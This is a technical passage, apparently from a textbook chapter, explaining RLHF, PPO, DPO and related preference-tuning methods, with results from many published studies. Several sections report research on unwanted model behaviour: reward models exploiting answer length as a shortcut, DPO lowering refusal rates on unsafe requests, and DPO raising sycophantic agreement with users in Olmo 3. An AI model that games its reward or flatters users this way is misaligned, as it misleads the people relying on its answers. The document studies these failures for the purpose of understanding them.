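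Nobody can compute this policy exactly for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers of 20 tokens. Developers therefore approximate the policy, and often stop well short of it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set β at 0.001 for Anthropic's assistant. The KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty typically lowered the average score by less than 0.1. When two answers' scores differ by 0.1, the predicted preference is only 52.5% to 47.5%, and the researchers thought a penalty that small might be unnecessary.

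### Best-of-n and rejection sampling

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of n sampled answers and involves no further training. In the example above, best-of-2 returns B unless both samples are A, so the probability of B rises from 0.20 to 0.36. With ten samples it is 0.89.

The drawback is that every reply takes n times as much compute to generate. Rejection sampling, which Meta used for Llama 2, moves this computation into training by fine-tuning the model on its own best-scoring answers, with the same loss as in SFT. It is named after a statistical technique that draws samples from a distribution that is easy to sample from and rejects those that fail a test. Lambert reports that OpenAI's WebGPT and Anthropic's assistant also used some form of it. In the Manning edition of his textbook, he calls it one of the most widely used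 and least documented methods, with no standard implementation.

Because best-of-n is simple, it is also useful for comparing scoring methods. Stiennon and colleagues compared their reward models with ROUGE, an older measure that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. When they picked summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked at a smaller n and at a much lower level than when they picked by reward model.

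Sampling can't move a model very far, though. Best-of-n changes the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of less than ln n, which is 2.8 for 16 samples. A divergence of 20 would take at least 485 million samples per prompt. RL has no such limit. Stiennon and colleagues pushed one policy to a divergence of 250, but people liked the summaries less under such heavy optimization, even as the predicted scores rose.

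### Proximal policy optimization

PPO became the standard RL algorithm for RLHF. It dates from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which tested it on simulated control problems. Following the outline in *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024), one iteration for a language model looks like this:

1. **Sample.** The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the software stores the probability the policy gave to each token.
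2. **Score.** The reward model scores each finished answer. The software subtracts the KL penalty, usually token by token.
3. **Estimate the advantage.** A second network, the value model, looks at the prompt and the answer so far and predicts the final reward. The advantage of a token measures how much better the result was than predicted.
4. **Update.** The software takes several small training steps on the batch. They make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable, and they improve the value model's predictions. The next iteration starts with fresh answers.

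The value model matters because some prompts are easier than others. Suppose it predicts a reward of 2 for a prompt, and two answers score 2.5 and 1.5. Their advantages are roughly +0.5 and −0.5, so the update makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. If the update used the raw scores, it would make both more likely.

PPO reuses each batch for several steps, and by the last of these the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. To keep the two close, PPO maximizes a clipped objective:

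$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\right)\right],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here A_t is the advantage of the token at position t, π_old is the policy that generated the batch, and clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Suppose ε = 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10 under π_old. If its advantage is positive, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.12 and is flat after that. If its advantage is negative, the objective rises as the probability falls to 0.08 and is flat below that. The minimum makes the limit one-sided, so if the probability of a token with a positive advantage has dropped to 0.05, the unclipped term applies and the update can still correct the drop in full.

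*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as a way to approximate, with little computation, a trust region, which is a zone around the current policy that an update may not leave. Clipping limits change within a single iteration, measured from the policy that generated the current batch, whereas the KL penalty limits change over the whole run, measured from a fixed reference model.

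PPO needs four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. In Stiennon and colleagues' largest experiment, each of the four had 6.7 billion parameters, including the supervised model used as the reference, for a total of nearly 27 billion. They kept the policy and value model in separate networks, despite the extra memory, because updates to the value model damaged the policy early in training when the two shared a network. OpenAI started InstructGPT's value model as a copy of the 6-billion-parameter reward model, so both were far smaller than the largest policy.

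The RL stage for the 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer took about 320 GPU-days. For the largest InstructGPT model, RL took about 12 times as much compute as SFT, but under 2% of what OpenAI had used to pre-train GPT-3.

PPO also has many settings to tune, including β, ε, the learning rates and the number of steps per batch. Bai and colleagues had to stop some runs early because they became unstable, and found small models generally harder to stabilize than large ones. Lambert writes that RL takes far more infrastructure than SFT or DPO, but that its updates "generally help the model a lot."

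### What the early experiments found

Before anyone applied the method to chatbots, Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that a learned reward could replace a hand-written one. In eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched policies trained on the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons per game, policies learned a good deal in most of the seven Atari games tested, but the Q*bert policy never got past the first level.

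Christiano and colleagues also found that feedback had to continue during training. When they used only comparisons from the start of a run, the Pong policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies.

Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text in 2020. They fine-tuned GPT-3-style models to summarize Reddit posts, collected about 65,000 human comparisons of summaries, fitted a reward model and trained against it with PPO. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to those written by the original posters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model did better still, and 45% of its summaries got the top rating of 7 out of 7, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size. It also wrote good summaries of news articles without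 having been fine-tuned on any.

Longer summaries explained about a third of the larger model's lead over its supervised counterpart. After correcting for length, labelers still preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries about 65% of the time. A bigger limitation is that Stiennon and colleagues were unable to put the same labeling effort into high-quality demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from RL and how much from thousands of hours of careful human work.

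InstructGPT extended this from one task to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. They also preferred InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter SFT model about 73% of the time, a comparison that is more informative about the RL stage. Labelers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had.

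Besides being better liked than GPT-3, InstructGPT made things up less often on tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt (21% of the time, versus 41% for GPT-3). But it still accepted false premises. For example, when OpenAI asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the largest InstructGPT model gave several possible reasons.

RL also made the model worse at some things. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports lower scores on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), on choosing sensible endings for short passages (HellaSwag), and on translation from French. It calls this an "alignment tax," because such losses give developers a reason to prefer the untrained model. OpenAI's remedy was to keep practicing next-token prediction during RL by adding a third term to the objective:

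$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\left[\log\pi(x)\right]$$

Here x is a passage from the pre-training data, and γ is the term's weight. Adding the term reduced the performance losses on every dataset and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, with little effect on labelers' preferences. Scores on DROP, SQuAD and translation stayed somewhat below GPT-3's. Increasing β instead lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the DROP and SQuAD scores.

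Anthropic described its own assistant a month after InstructGPT was published. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Workers collecting helpfulness data picked the better reply, while those trying to provoke harmful behavior picked the more harmful one. Anthropic skipped SFT on human demonstrations and went almost straight to RL, using 137,000 prompts from its comparison data and another 369,000 written by a language model.

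Bai and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. RLHF lowered the small models' scores on standard benchmarks. The two largest models generally improved when they had to answer without examples, and did about as well as before when they were given examples. They improved on HellaSwag, among other tests, with no pre-training data mixed into their RLHF training. OpenAI's models got worse on HellaSwag, so whether RLHF lowers benchmark scores probably depends on the details of the training method as well as the size of the model.

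Anthropic also retrained the reward model and policy about once a week and gave the new policy to the crowdworkers. To test whether this helped, Bai and colleagues trained two policies on equal amounts of data, about 44,000 comparisons each. One set came entirely from the initial models, and the other was an even mix that included comparisons of newer models' answers. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mix. They also preferred the final assistant's answers to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues warn against using this to predict how it would do on real tasks.

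### Does RLHF only change style?

Bai and colleagues asked whether RLHF teaches a model new skills or makes it favor some of the things it could already do, a question they called subtle and perhaps ill-defined. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the second view the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and later training teaches it which format to use with people.

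To test this, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no RL. On 300 test prompts, people rated its answers as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time, and as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. DaVinci003 came from a different base model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

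*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared a Llama 2 chat model with its base model, token by token. At each position in the chat model's answers, the researchers checked which tokens the base model ranked highest given the same preceding text. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Across three pairs of models, only 5–7% of tokens fell outside the top three, and many of these were words such as "However", "Here" and "cannot". Lin and colleagues then prompted base models with three well-written examples, a method they call URIAL. On their own test, base models prompted this way matched or beat some fine-tuned models, including Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model.

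The token counts are weaker evidence than they look, because the base model was continuing text that the chat model had already steered. A few tokens can decide the rest of an answer, and a single "cannot" can make it a refusal instead of an attempt.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) report a result more troubling for RLHF itself, that much of the reward gain came from writing longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three public datasets and compared answers of similar length from before and after training. Improvement at a given length accounted for only 2% of the reward gain on WebGPT's questions, 27% on general conversations and 53% on technical questions. The rest came from length. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only a target length. On WebGPT's questions, simulated judges preferred the resulting answers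 to the SFT model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from ordinary PPO.

The simulated judges may themselves favor length, and the reward models were weak. The one for WebGPT predicted only 61.5% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Singhal and colleagues trace most of the problem to the reward models, which had learned to use length as a shortcut. PPO optimizes the reward model's score, so if that score depends on superficial features, the gains will be superficial too. Stiennon and colleagues, who worked closely with their labelers and trained on summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, found a much smaller effect of length.

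Later studies found limits to the hypothesis. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, an established conversation benchmark. URIAL fell short of fine-tuning, especially with stronger base models, though adding more good examples to the prompt narrowed the gap. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that about 100 training examples were enough to teach a model style and formatting. The model's answers to mathematics and multi-step questions looked right at that point but were still wrong, and its reasoning kept improving with more examples.

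*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to separate the two kinds of change by retraining only a model's output layer. This was enough for safety and for removing toxic language, but the resulting model still did worse than the fully trained one on mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

Part of the dispute is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a measure: the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a given score on a task. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's weights, all of which count toward its length. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model to 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school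 mathematics problems. Without such a program, none of the base models they tested scored above 30%. A program that short is very unlikely to have taught the model arithmetic.

Post-training still made a large difference by the same measure. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could get the SmolLM3 base model to at most 58.4% on GSM8K, and approaching that score took a program of about 6 gigabytes. The post-trained version reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte barely improved its score. Some of the difference may come from the developers having included GSM8K's training problems in post-training.

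These results fit Lambert's view that post-training mostly draws out existing abilities only when the recipe is light. The gains in reasoning and the halving of made-up facts in InstructGPT don't fit the stronger claim that post-training changes only style. None of these experiments used as much compute for RL as for pre-training, so they can't show what RL at that scale adds.

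## Tuning directly on preference pairs

In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to human comparisons and then use RL to train the policy against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that a single loss function can train the policy directly on the comparisons. DPO needs no separate reward model, but it still has a reward, which developers can calculate from the policy's own probabilities.

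### From rewards to probabilities

The derivation starts from the ideal policy for the KL-penalized objective, which multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(reward/β) and divides by the total, Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

Anyone who had the ideal policy could therefore work backwards to the reward it was ideal for, except that nobody can compute Z(x). The Bradley–Terry formula, however, uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels:

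$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The last step is to put this difference into the loss for training a reward model, with the policy in training, π_θ, in place of the ideal one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

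The quantity β ln(π_θ/π_ref) is the implicit reward. It is positive when the policy is more likely than the reference model to generate an answer, and negative when it is less likely.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so every implicit reward is 0 and the loss on every pair is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training widens the margin, which is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. In each update, a pair with a margin of 0 gets a weight of 0.5, and the weight shrinks toward 0 as the margin grows, so training concentrates on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

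### What the derivation assumes

In theory, DPO and RLHF have the same best policy under certain conditions. Even when those conditions hold, a real training run with one method may produce a different policy from a run with the other.

The reference model must give every answer some probability, or DPO's probability ratio is undefined. The Bradley–Terry loss must also have a minimum at finite rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that when it does, DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy, even if people's preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. If preferences don't follow that model, DPO inherits its errors.

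The comparisons also have to cover the answers the policy might give. Suppose there are three possible answers and the data compare only the first two. The loss then depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of those two, not on the probability of the third. A preference dataset typically has two answers per prompt, out of a vast number of possible ones, so this condition never holds for a language model.

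### When both answers become less likely

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default in their experiments. With that value, if the log-probability of the chosen answer rises by 2 and that of the rejected answer falls by 5, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 5) = 0.7 and the loss is ln(1 + e^−0.7) ≈ 0.40. If they instead fall by 3 and 10 respectively, the margin is 0.1 × (−3 + 10) = 0.7 and the loss is the same, but the policy has become about 20 times less likely to write the answer that people preferred. Some other answers must have become more likely, and the loss does not depend on which ones.

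Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the probability goes to equally good answers. To find out where the probability goes, they had three small models agree or disagree with statements in a single token. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one prompt at a time.

The preferred token lost probability in every case. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but most of the probability moved to variants such as lowercase "yes". The results were worse when the two tokens had similar meanings. Training OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

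This happens because each token has a vector, and an update moves the model's internal state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. To simplify, suppose each vector is a single number that measures agreement: +3 for "Yes", −3 for "No" and −4 for "Never". If "No" is preferred to "Never", the update's direction is −3 − (−4) = +1, toward agreement. A step in that direction changes each token's score in proportion to its number, so "Yes" gains 3 units, "No" loses 3 and "Never" loses 4. This raises "No" relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but it also makes "Yes" the most likely answer.

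For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score that a developer can compute before training:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

H_w is the sum of the internal vectors that the model computes at each position of the chosen answer, and H_l is the same sum for the rejected answer. A higher score means the answers are more similar. When models were trained on sets of 512 pairs with different scores, the chosen answers gained probability in the low-scoring sets and lost more probability as the scores increased. An earlier proposed measure, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict displacement.

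The most worrying experiment used DPO to try to make two models, Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. Both had already been through safety training. Each model wrote two answers per request. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model chose between the answers when both or neither were refusals. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so most of the training taught the models to prefer one refusal to another. DPO instead lowered Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more.

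These were small models trained only to refuse, with no other data to stabilize training. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that DPO has improved many general-purpose models, so displacement is probably harmless in much ordinary use.

Later papers add possible causes and remedies. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that an update on one pair also changes the probability of related answers in other pairs, and suggests that this interference contributes to displacement. Interference can't be the whole explanation, since Razin and colleagues saw displacement with a single prompt. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) cites an analysis in which DPO depended heavily on the SFT model it started from and tended to prioritize lowering the rejected answer's probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*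 (2026) proposes replacing the KL divergence in the objective with other measures of distance. The problem isn't solved. In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* still called it a "critical issue" for direct methods.

### Why DPO spread

DPO made preference tuning practical for groups that could not run PPO. It keeps only two of PPO's four models (the policy and the reference model), generates no responses during training, and works on any existing dataset of preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues give the whole loss function in a few lines of Python.

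They also reported that DPO worked at least as well as PPO. In their most controlled test, GPT-2 Large had to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO earned the most reward at every level of KL divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that trained directly on the classifier's scores. Both methods pursue the same objective, so this result compares how well each one optimized it.

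The second test used a model with 6 billion parameters and the comparisons of Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues. GPT-4, as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. When people compared the two methods, they chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO.

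The evidence on dialogue is thinner. Rafailov and colleagues could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform an untuned base model, so they used best-of-128 sampling as a substitute for PPO. DPO matched or slightly exceeded the performance of that substitute. These results don't show how DPO compares with a carefully tuned PPO run on a large model. Later studies examined that comparison.

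### Zephyr and Llama 3

Zephyr 7B, which Hugging Face released in October 2023, showed that a developer could tune a model on preference pairs with little compute and no human labels. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned the open Mistral 7B model on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5. They built the preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored four models' answers to each of 64,000 prompts. They used the top-scoring answer as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. A training run typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

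Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, ahead of Meta's Llama 2 chat model (6.86), which has ten times as many parameters and was trained with RLHF on human comparisons. But GPT-4 scored the benchmark and had also labeled Zephyr's training pairs. Zephyr was much weaker than the commercial models at mathematics and coding, and Tunstall and colleagues did not train it for safety.

They also tested which steps mattered, using shorter runs:

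| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (% of wins) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8 |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| SFT, then more SFT on the chosen answers | 6.19 | 78.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1 |

DPO failed without SFT because the model had not learned the format of a conversation. Imitating the chosen answers did not help either, so the gain on MT-Bench seems to have come from contrasting them with the rejected ones. On AlpacaEval, which counts wins against an older OpenAI model, the gain from this short DPO run was within the margin of error. The final Zephyr, trained with three passes of DPO over the data, reached a win rate of 90.6%. Its benchmark scores were higher than after one pass, even though it ranked every training pair correctly by then, which would normally suggest harmful overfitting.

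Meta used DPO on models of up to 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training, each with these steps:

1. Annotators talked with the latest models. At each turn they compared answers from two different models and marked how strongly they preferred one. They sometimes improved the better answer, and the edited version then ranked above both.
2. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, except those with only a slight preference.
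3. A recent model wrote 10 to 30 answers to each of the annotators' prompts, and the reward model picked the best.
4. Meta fine-tuned the pre-trained model on these answers, together with synthetic examples and a small amount of human-curated data.
5. It trained the result with DPO, mainly on the newest comparisons, because their answers were closest to what the current policy would write.

The reward model filtered the SFT data, while the DPO pairs came from the annotators' comparisons. Meta also used automatic checks to filter SFT data. It generated about a million synthetic coding dialogues, ran the solutions through a parser, a style checker and unit tests, and kept only the dialogues that passed every check. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after the model revised them.

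Meta also tried PPO but found that DPO took less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions.

Meta had to modify the loss in two ways. First, it excluded formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a message. Both answers in a pair contain these tokens, so the loss was pushing their probability up and down at once. Meta suspected that this was why the model sometimes repeated itself at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Second, it added the SFT loss on the chosen answer, with a weight of 0.2. This term grows when the chosen answer becomes less likely, so it distinguishes the two cases in the worked example that plain DPO treats as equal.

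### What the main variants repair

Identity preference optimization (IPO) addresses a problem DPO has with preferences that look certain. If one answer always beats another in the data, a larger reward gap always fits better, so DPO pushes the loser's probability toward zero however large β is. Data can be this one-sided by chance. For example, if 80% of people would prefer A to B but only one person has compared them, the dataset will probably show a unanimous preference for A. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less prone to these extreme probabilities because reward models, in practice, don't fit the labels perfectly, which keeps the gap finite.

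IPO gives the gap a target instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right],\qquad h=\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

At β = 0.1 the target is 5. In the worked example h is 7, so IPO would lower it toward 5. Suppose there are only two answers, each with a reference probability of 0.5, and the first always wins. DPO moves the first answer's probability toward 1 at any β, while IPO stops at 0.62 for β = 1 and at 0.99 for β = 0.1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with a handful of possible answers. IPO also doesn't prevent displacement. Its loss depends only on h, which is 7 in both versions of the worked example, and Razin and colleagues observed the same drops in probability with IPO as with DPO.

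Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) trains on single answers labeled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. Many products collect such labels as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which DPO can't use. KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The method computes an implicit reward for each answer, compares it with a baseline, and treats good and bad answers separately. According to *MR-Align* (2025), this makes it robust when a dataset has many more labels of one kind than the other. *KTO* (2024) reports that the method matches or outperforms those that train on pairs, but concludes that no single loss function is best in every setting.

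Simple preference optimization (SimPO) does without the reference model. Its reward is the average log-probability per token, multiplied by β, and the chosen answer has to win by at least a set margin γ. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) writes out the loss, which for one pair is

$$-\ln\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\ln\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\ln\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

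where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. DPO compares each probability with the reference model's, so it can rank a pair correctly while the policy remains more likely to write the rejected answer. SimPO ranks answers by the policy's own probabilities. The averaging matters because every extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability. If a 200-token answer has a total of −160 and a 50-token answer has −50, the longer one looks far less likely overall, yet its average is higher, at −0.8 against −1.0.

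*SimPO* (2024) reports better results than earlier methods without exploiting response length. It also notes that DPO can use as little memory as SimPO if developers run the reference model separately. The drawback of SimPO's simplicity is that its loss does not measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

In iterative DPO, the developer samples answers from the latest policy, has people or a model label them, trains on them with the same DPO loss, and repeats the process, as Meta did for Llama 3. The new pairs reflect the policy's current mistakes. They can also bring displacement back, because a policy that already behaves well tends to produce two similar answers, like the pairs of refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment. Meta discarded near-ties and sampled from two different models, which should reduce that risk.

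### DPO in Olmo 3

In fully open recipes, DPO has become a middle stage. The Allen Institute for AI used the same sequence for Olmo 3 in 2025 as it had for Tülu 3 (SFT, DPO, then RL with verifiable rewards), but it changed the source of many of the preference pairs.

The Tülu 3 pairs began with 271,000 prompts. Many models, some much larger than the 8-billion-parameter policy, wrote the answers, and GPT-4o judged them at a cost of about $10,000. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes a cheaper recipe in which one small model writes all the chosen answers and an even smaller one writes all the rejected ones. This needs no judge because the larger model's answer is usually better. Both answers can be worse than what the policy already writes, because DPO learns from the difference between the two.

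According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3's DPO data include 125,000 pairs of this kind, another 125,000 based on GPT-4.1's judgments of answers from 23 open models, and 10,000 from longer conversations. Two models can differ in unwanted habits as well as in quality. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement, or going along with the user, more than doubled during the DPO stage. Training on the delta learning pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone, and the sycophancy persisted through the RL stage that followed.

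## Choosing between fixed pairs and fresh scored outputs

DPO trains a policy on fixed preference pairs, while PPO and other online methods train it on fresh answers scored by a reward model. The online route takes more compute and engineering, and a short argument suggests that it should give nothing in return:

1. Developers fit the reward model to the same human comparisons that DPO would use.
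2. Fresh answers add no human judgments, because the reward model labels them.
3. Processing data can lose information but cannot create any, a result known as the data-processing inequality.
4. A policy trained through a reward model therefore can't learn more about people's preferences than one trained on the comparisons directly.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, make the argument exact. Suppose reward models and policies can represent the same set of reward functions, and training always finds an exact optimum. They prove that fitting a reward model and optimizing against it then has the same solutions as fitting the policy to the pairs, however few pairs there are. (With a reference model, the proof also assumes that the network can represent the best policy.)

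In practice, online training has usually done better.

### What the comparisons found

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared offline DPO, iterative DPO and PPO on dialogue and programming. The dialogue models had 7 billion parameters and the programming models 34 billion.

| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue (HH-RLHF): score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
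| Safety (SafeRLHF): answers rated safe | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety (SafeRLHF): helpfulness relative to a public model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| Programming (APPS): introductory problems solved | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Programming (APPS): competition problems solved | 3.9% | – | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| Programming (CodeContests): problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

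Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety, but its answers were much less helpful. In direct comparisons of dialogue answers judged by GPT-4, PPO won 42% to 30% against offline DPO and 36% to 28% against iterative DPO; the rest were ties.

We can learn less about the puzzle from the programming results. PPO's reward in those experiments came from running test cases, so every new answer provided new information. Offline DPO's score of zero also looks like the result of a broken training run, since the model solved 15.2% of the problems before training and wrote meaningless fragments of code afterward.

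PPO needed careful tuning to get these results. With a batch size of 64, it cut the share of introductory APPS problems solved from 38.6% to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages within each batch brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy raised it to 44.4%. The first result alone would have made PPO look worse than iterative DPO.

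The advantage was smaller in a broader test. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with DPO and with PPO on the same pairs from each of five datasets, and averaged scores from 11 benchmarks. PPO did better on all five datasets, but by only 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. The PPO runs by Malik and colleagues likewise only matched the comparable DPO model.

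The choice of data mattered far more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 datasets, and the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 for the SFT model. The best dataset was a version of UltraFeedback that averaged separate ratings for several qualities. The worst was the 2024 data from Chatbot Arena, a site where volunteers compare models; training on it lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The best dataset scored 9.5 points higher than the worst, while switching from DPO to PPO on the best dataset added 1.2 points. Using a reward model with 70 billion parameters instead of 13 billion added another 0.6.

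These studies compare PPO with DPO, which differ both in their loss functions and in where the answers come from. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used the IPO loss for both its online and offline policies. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, used in place of human judges, labeled a fixed set of pairs. The offline policy trained directly on those pairs. The online policy trained on fresh answers labeled by a smaller preference model, which had been fitted to the same pairs.

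On all four datasets, the online policies reached a higher peak win rate than the offline ones and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The difference was large for summarization and helpfulness, and smaller for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs, so better tuning can't explain the online advantage.

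### DPO on fresh answers

More recent work suggests that training on fresh answers matters more than choosing between DPO and RL. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on answers written by a copy of the policy, and varied how often they updated the copy. DPO is offline if the copy never changes and fully online if it changes after every training step. In every run, an automatic checker labeled the mathematics answers and one reward model labeled the answers to general instructions. They also trained the model with the RL algorithm GRPO.

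| Training | Math500 (% correct) | AlpacaEval (% of wins, corrected for length) |
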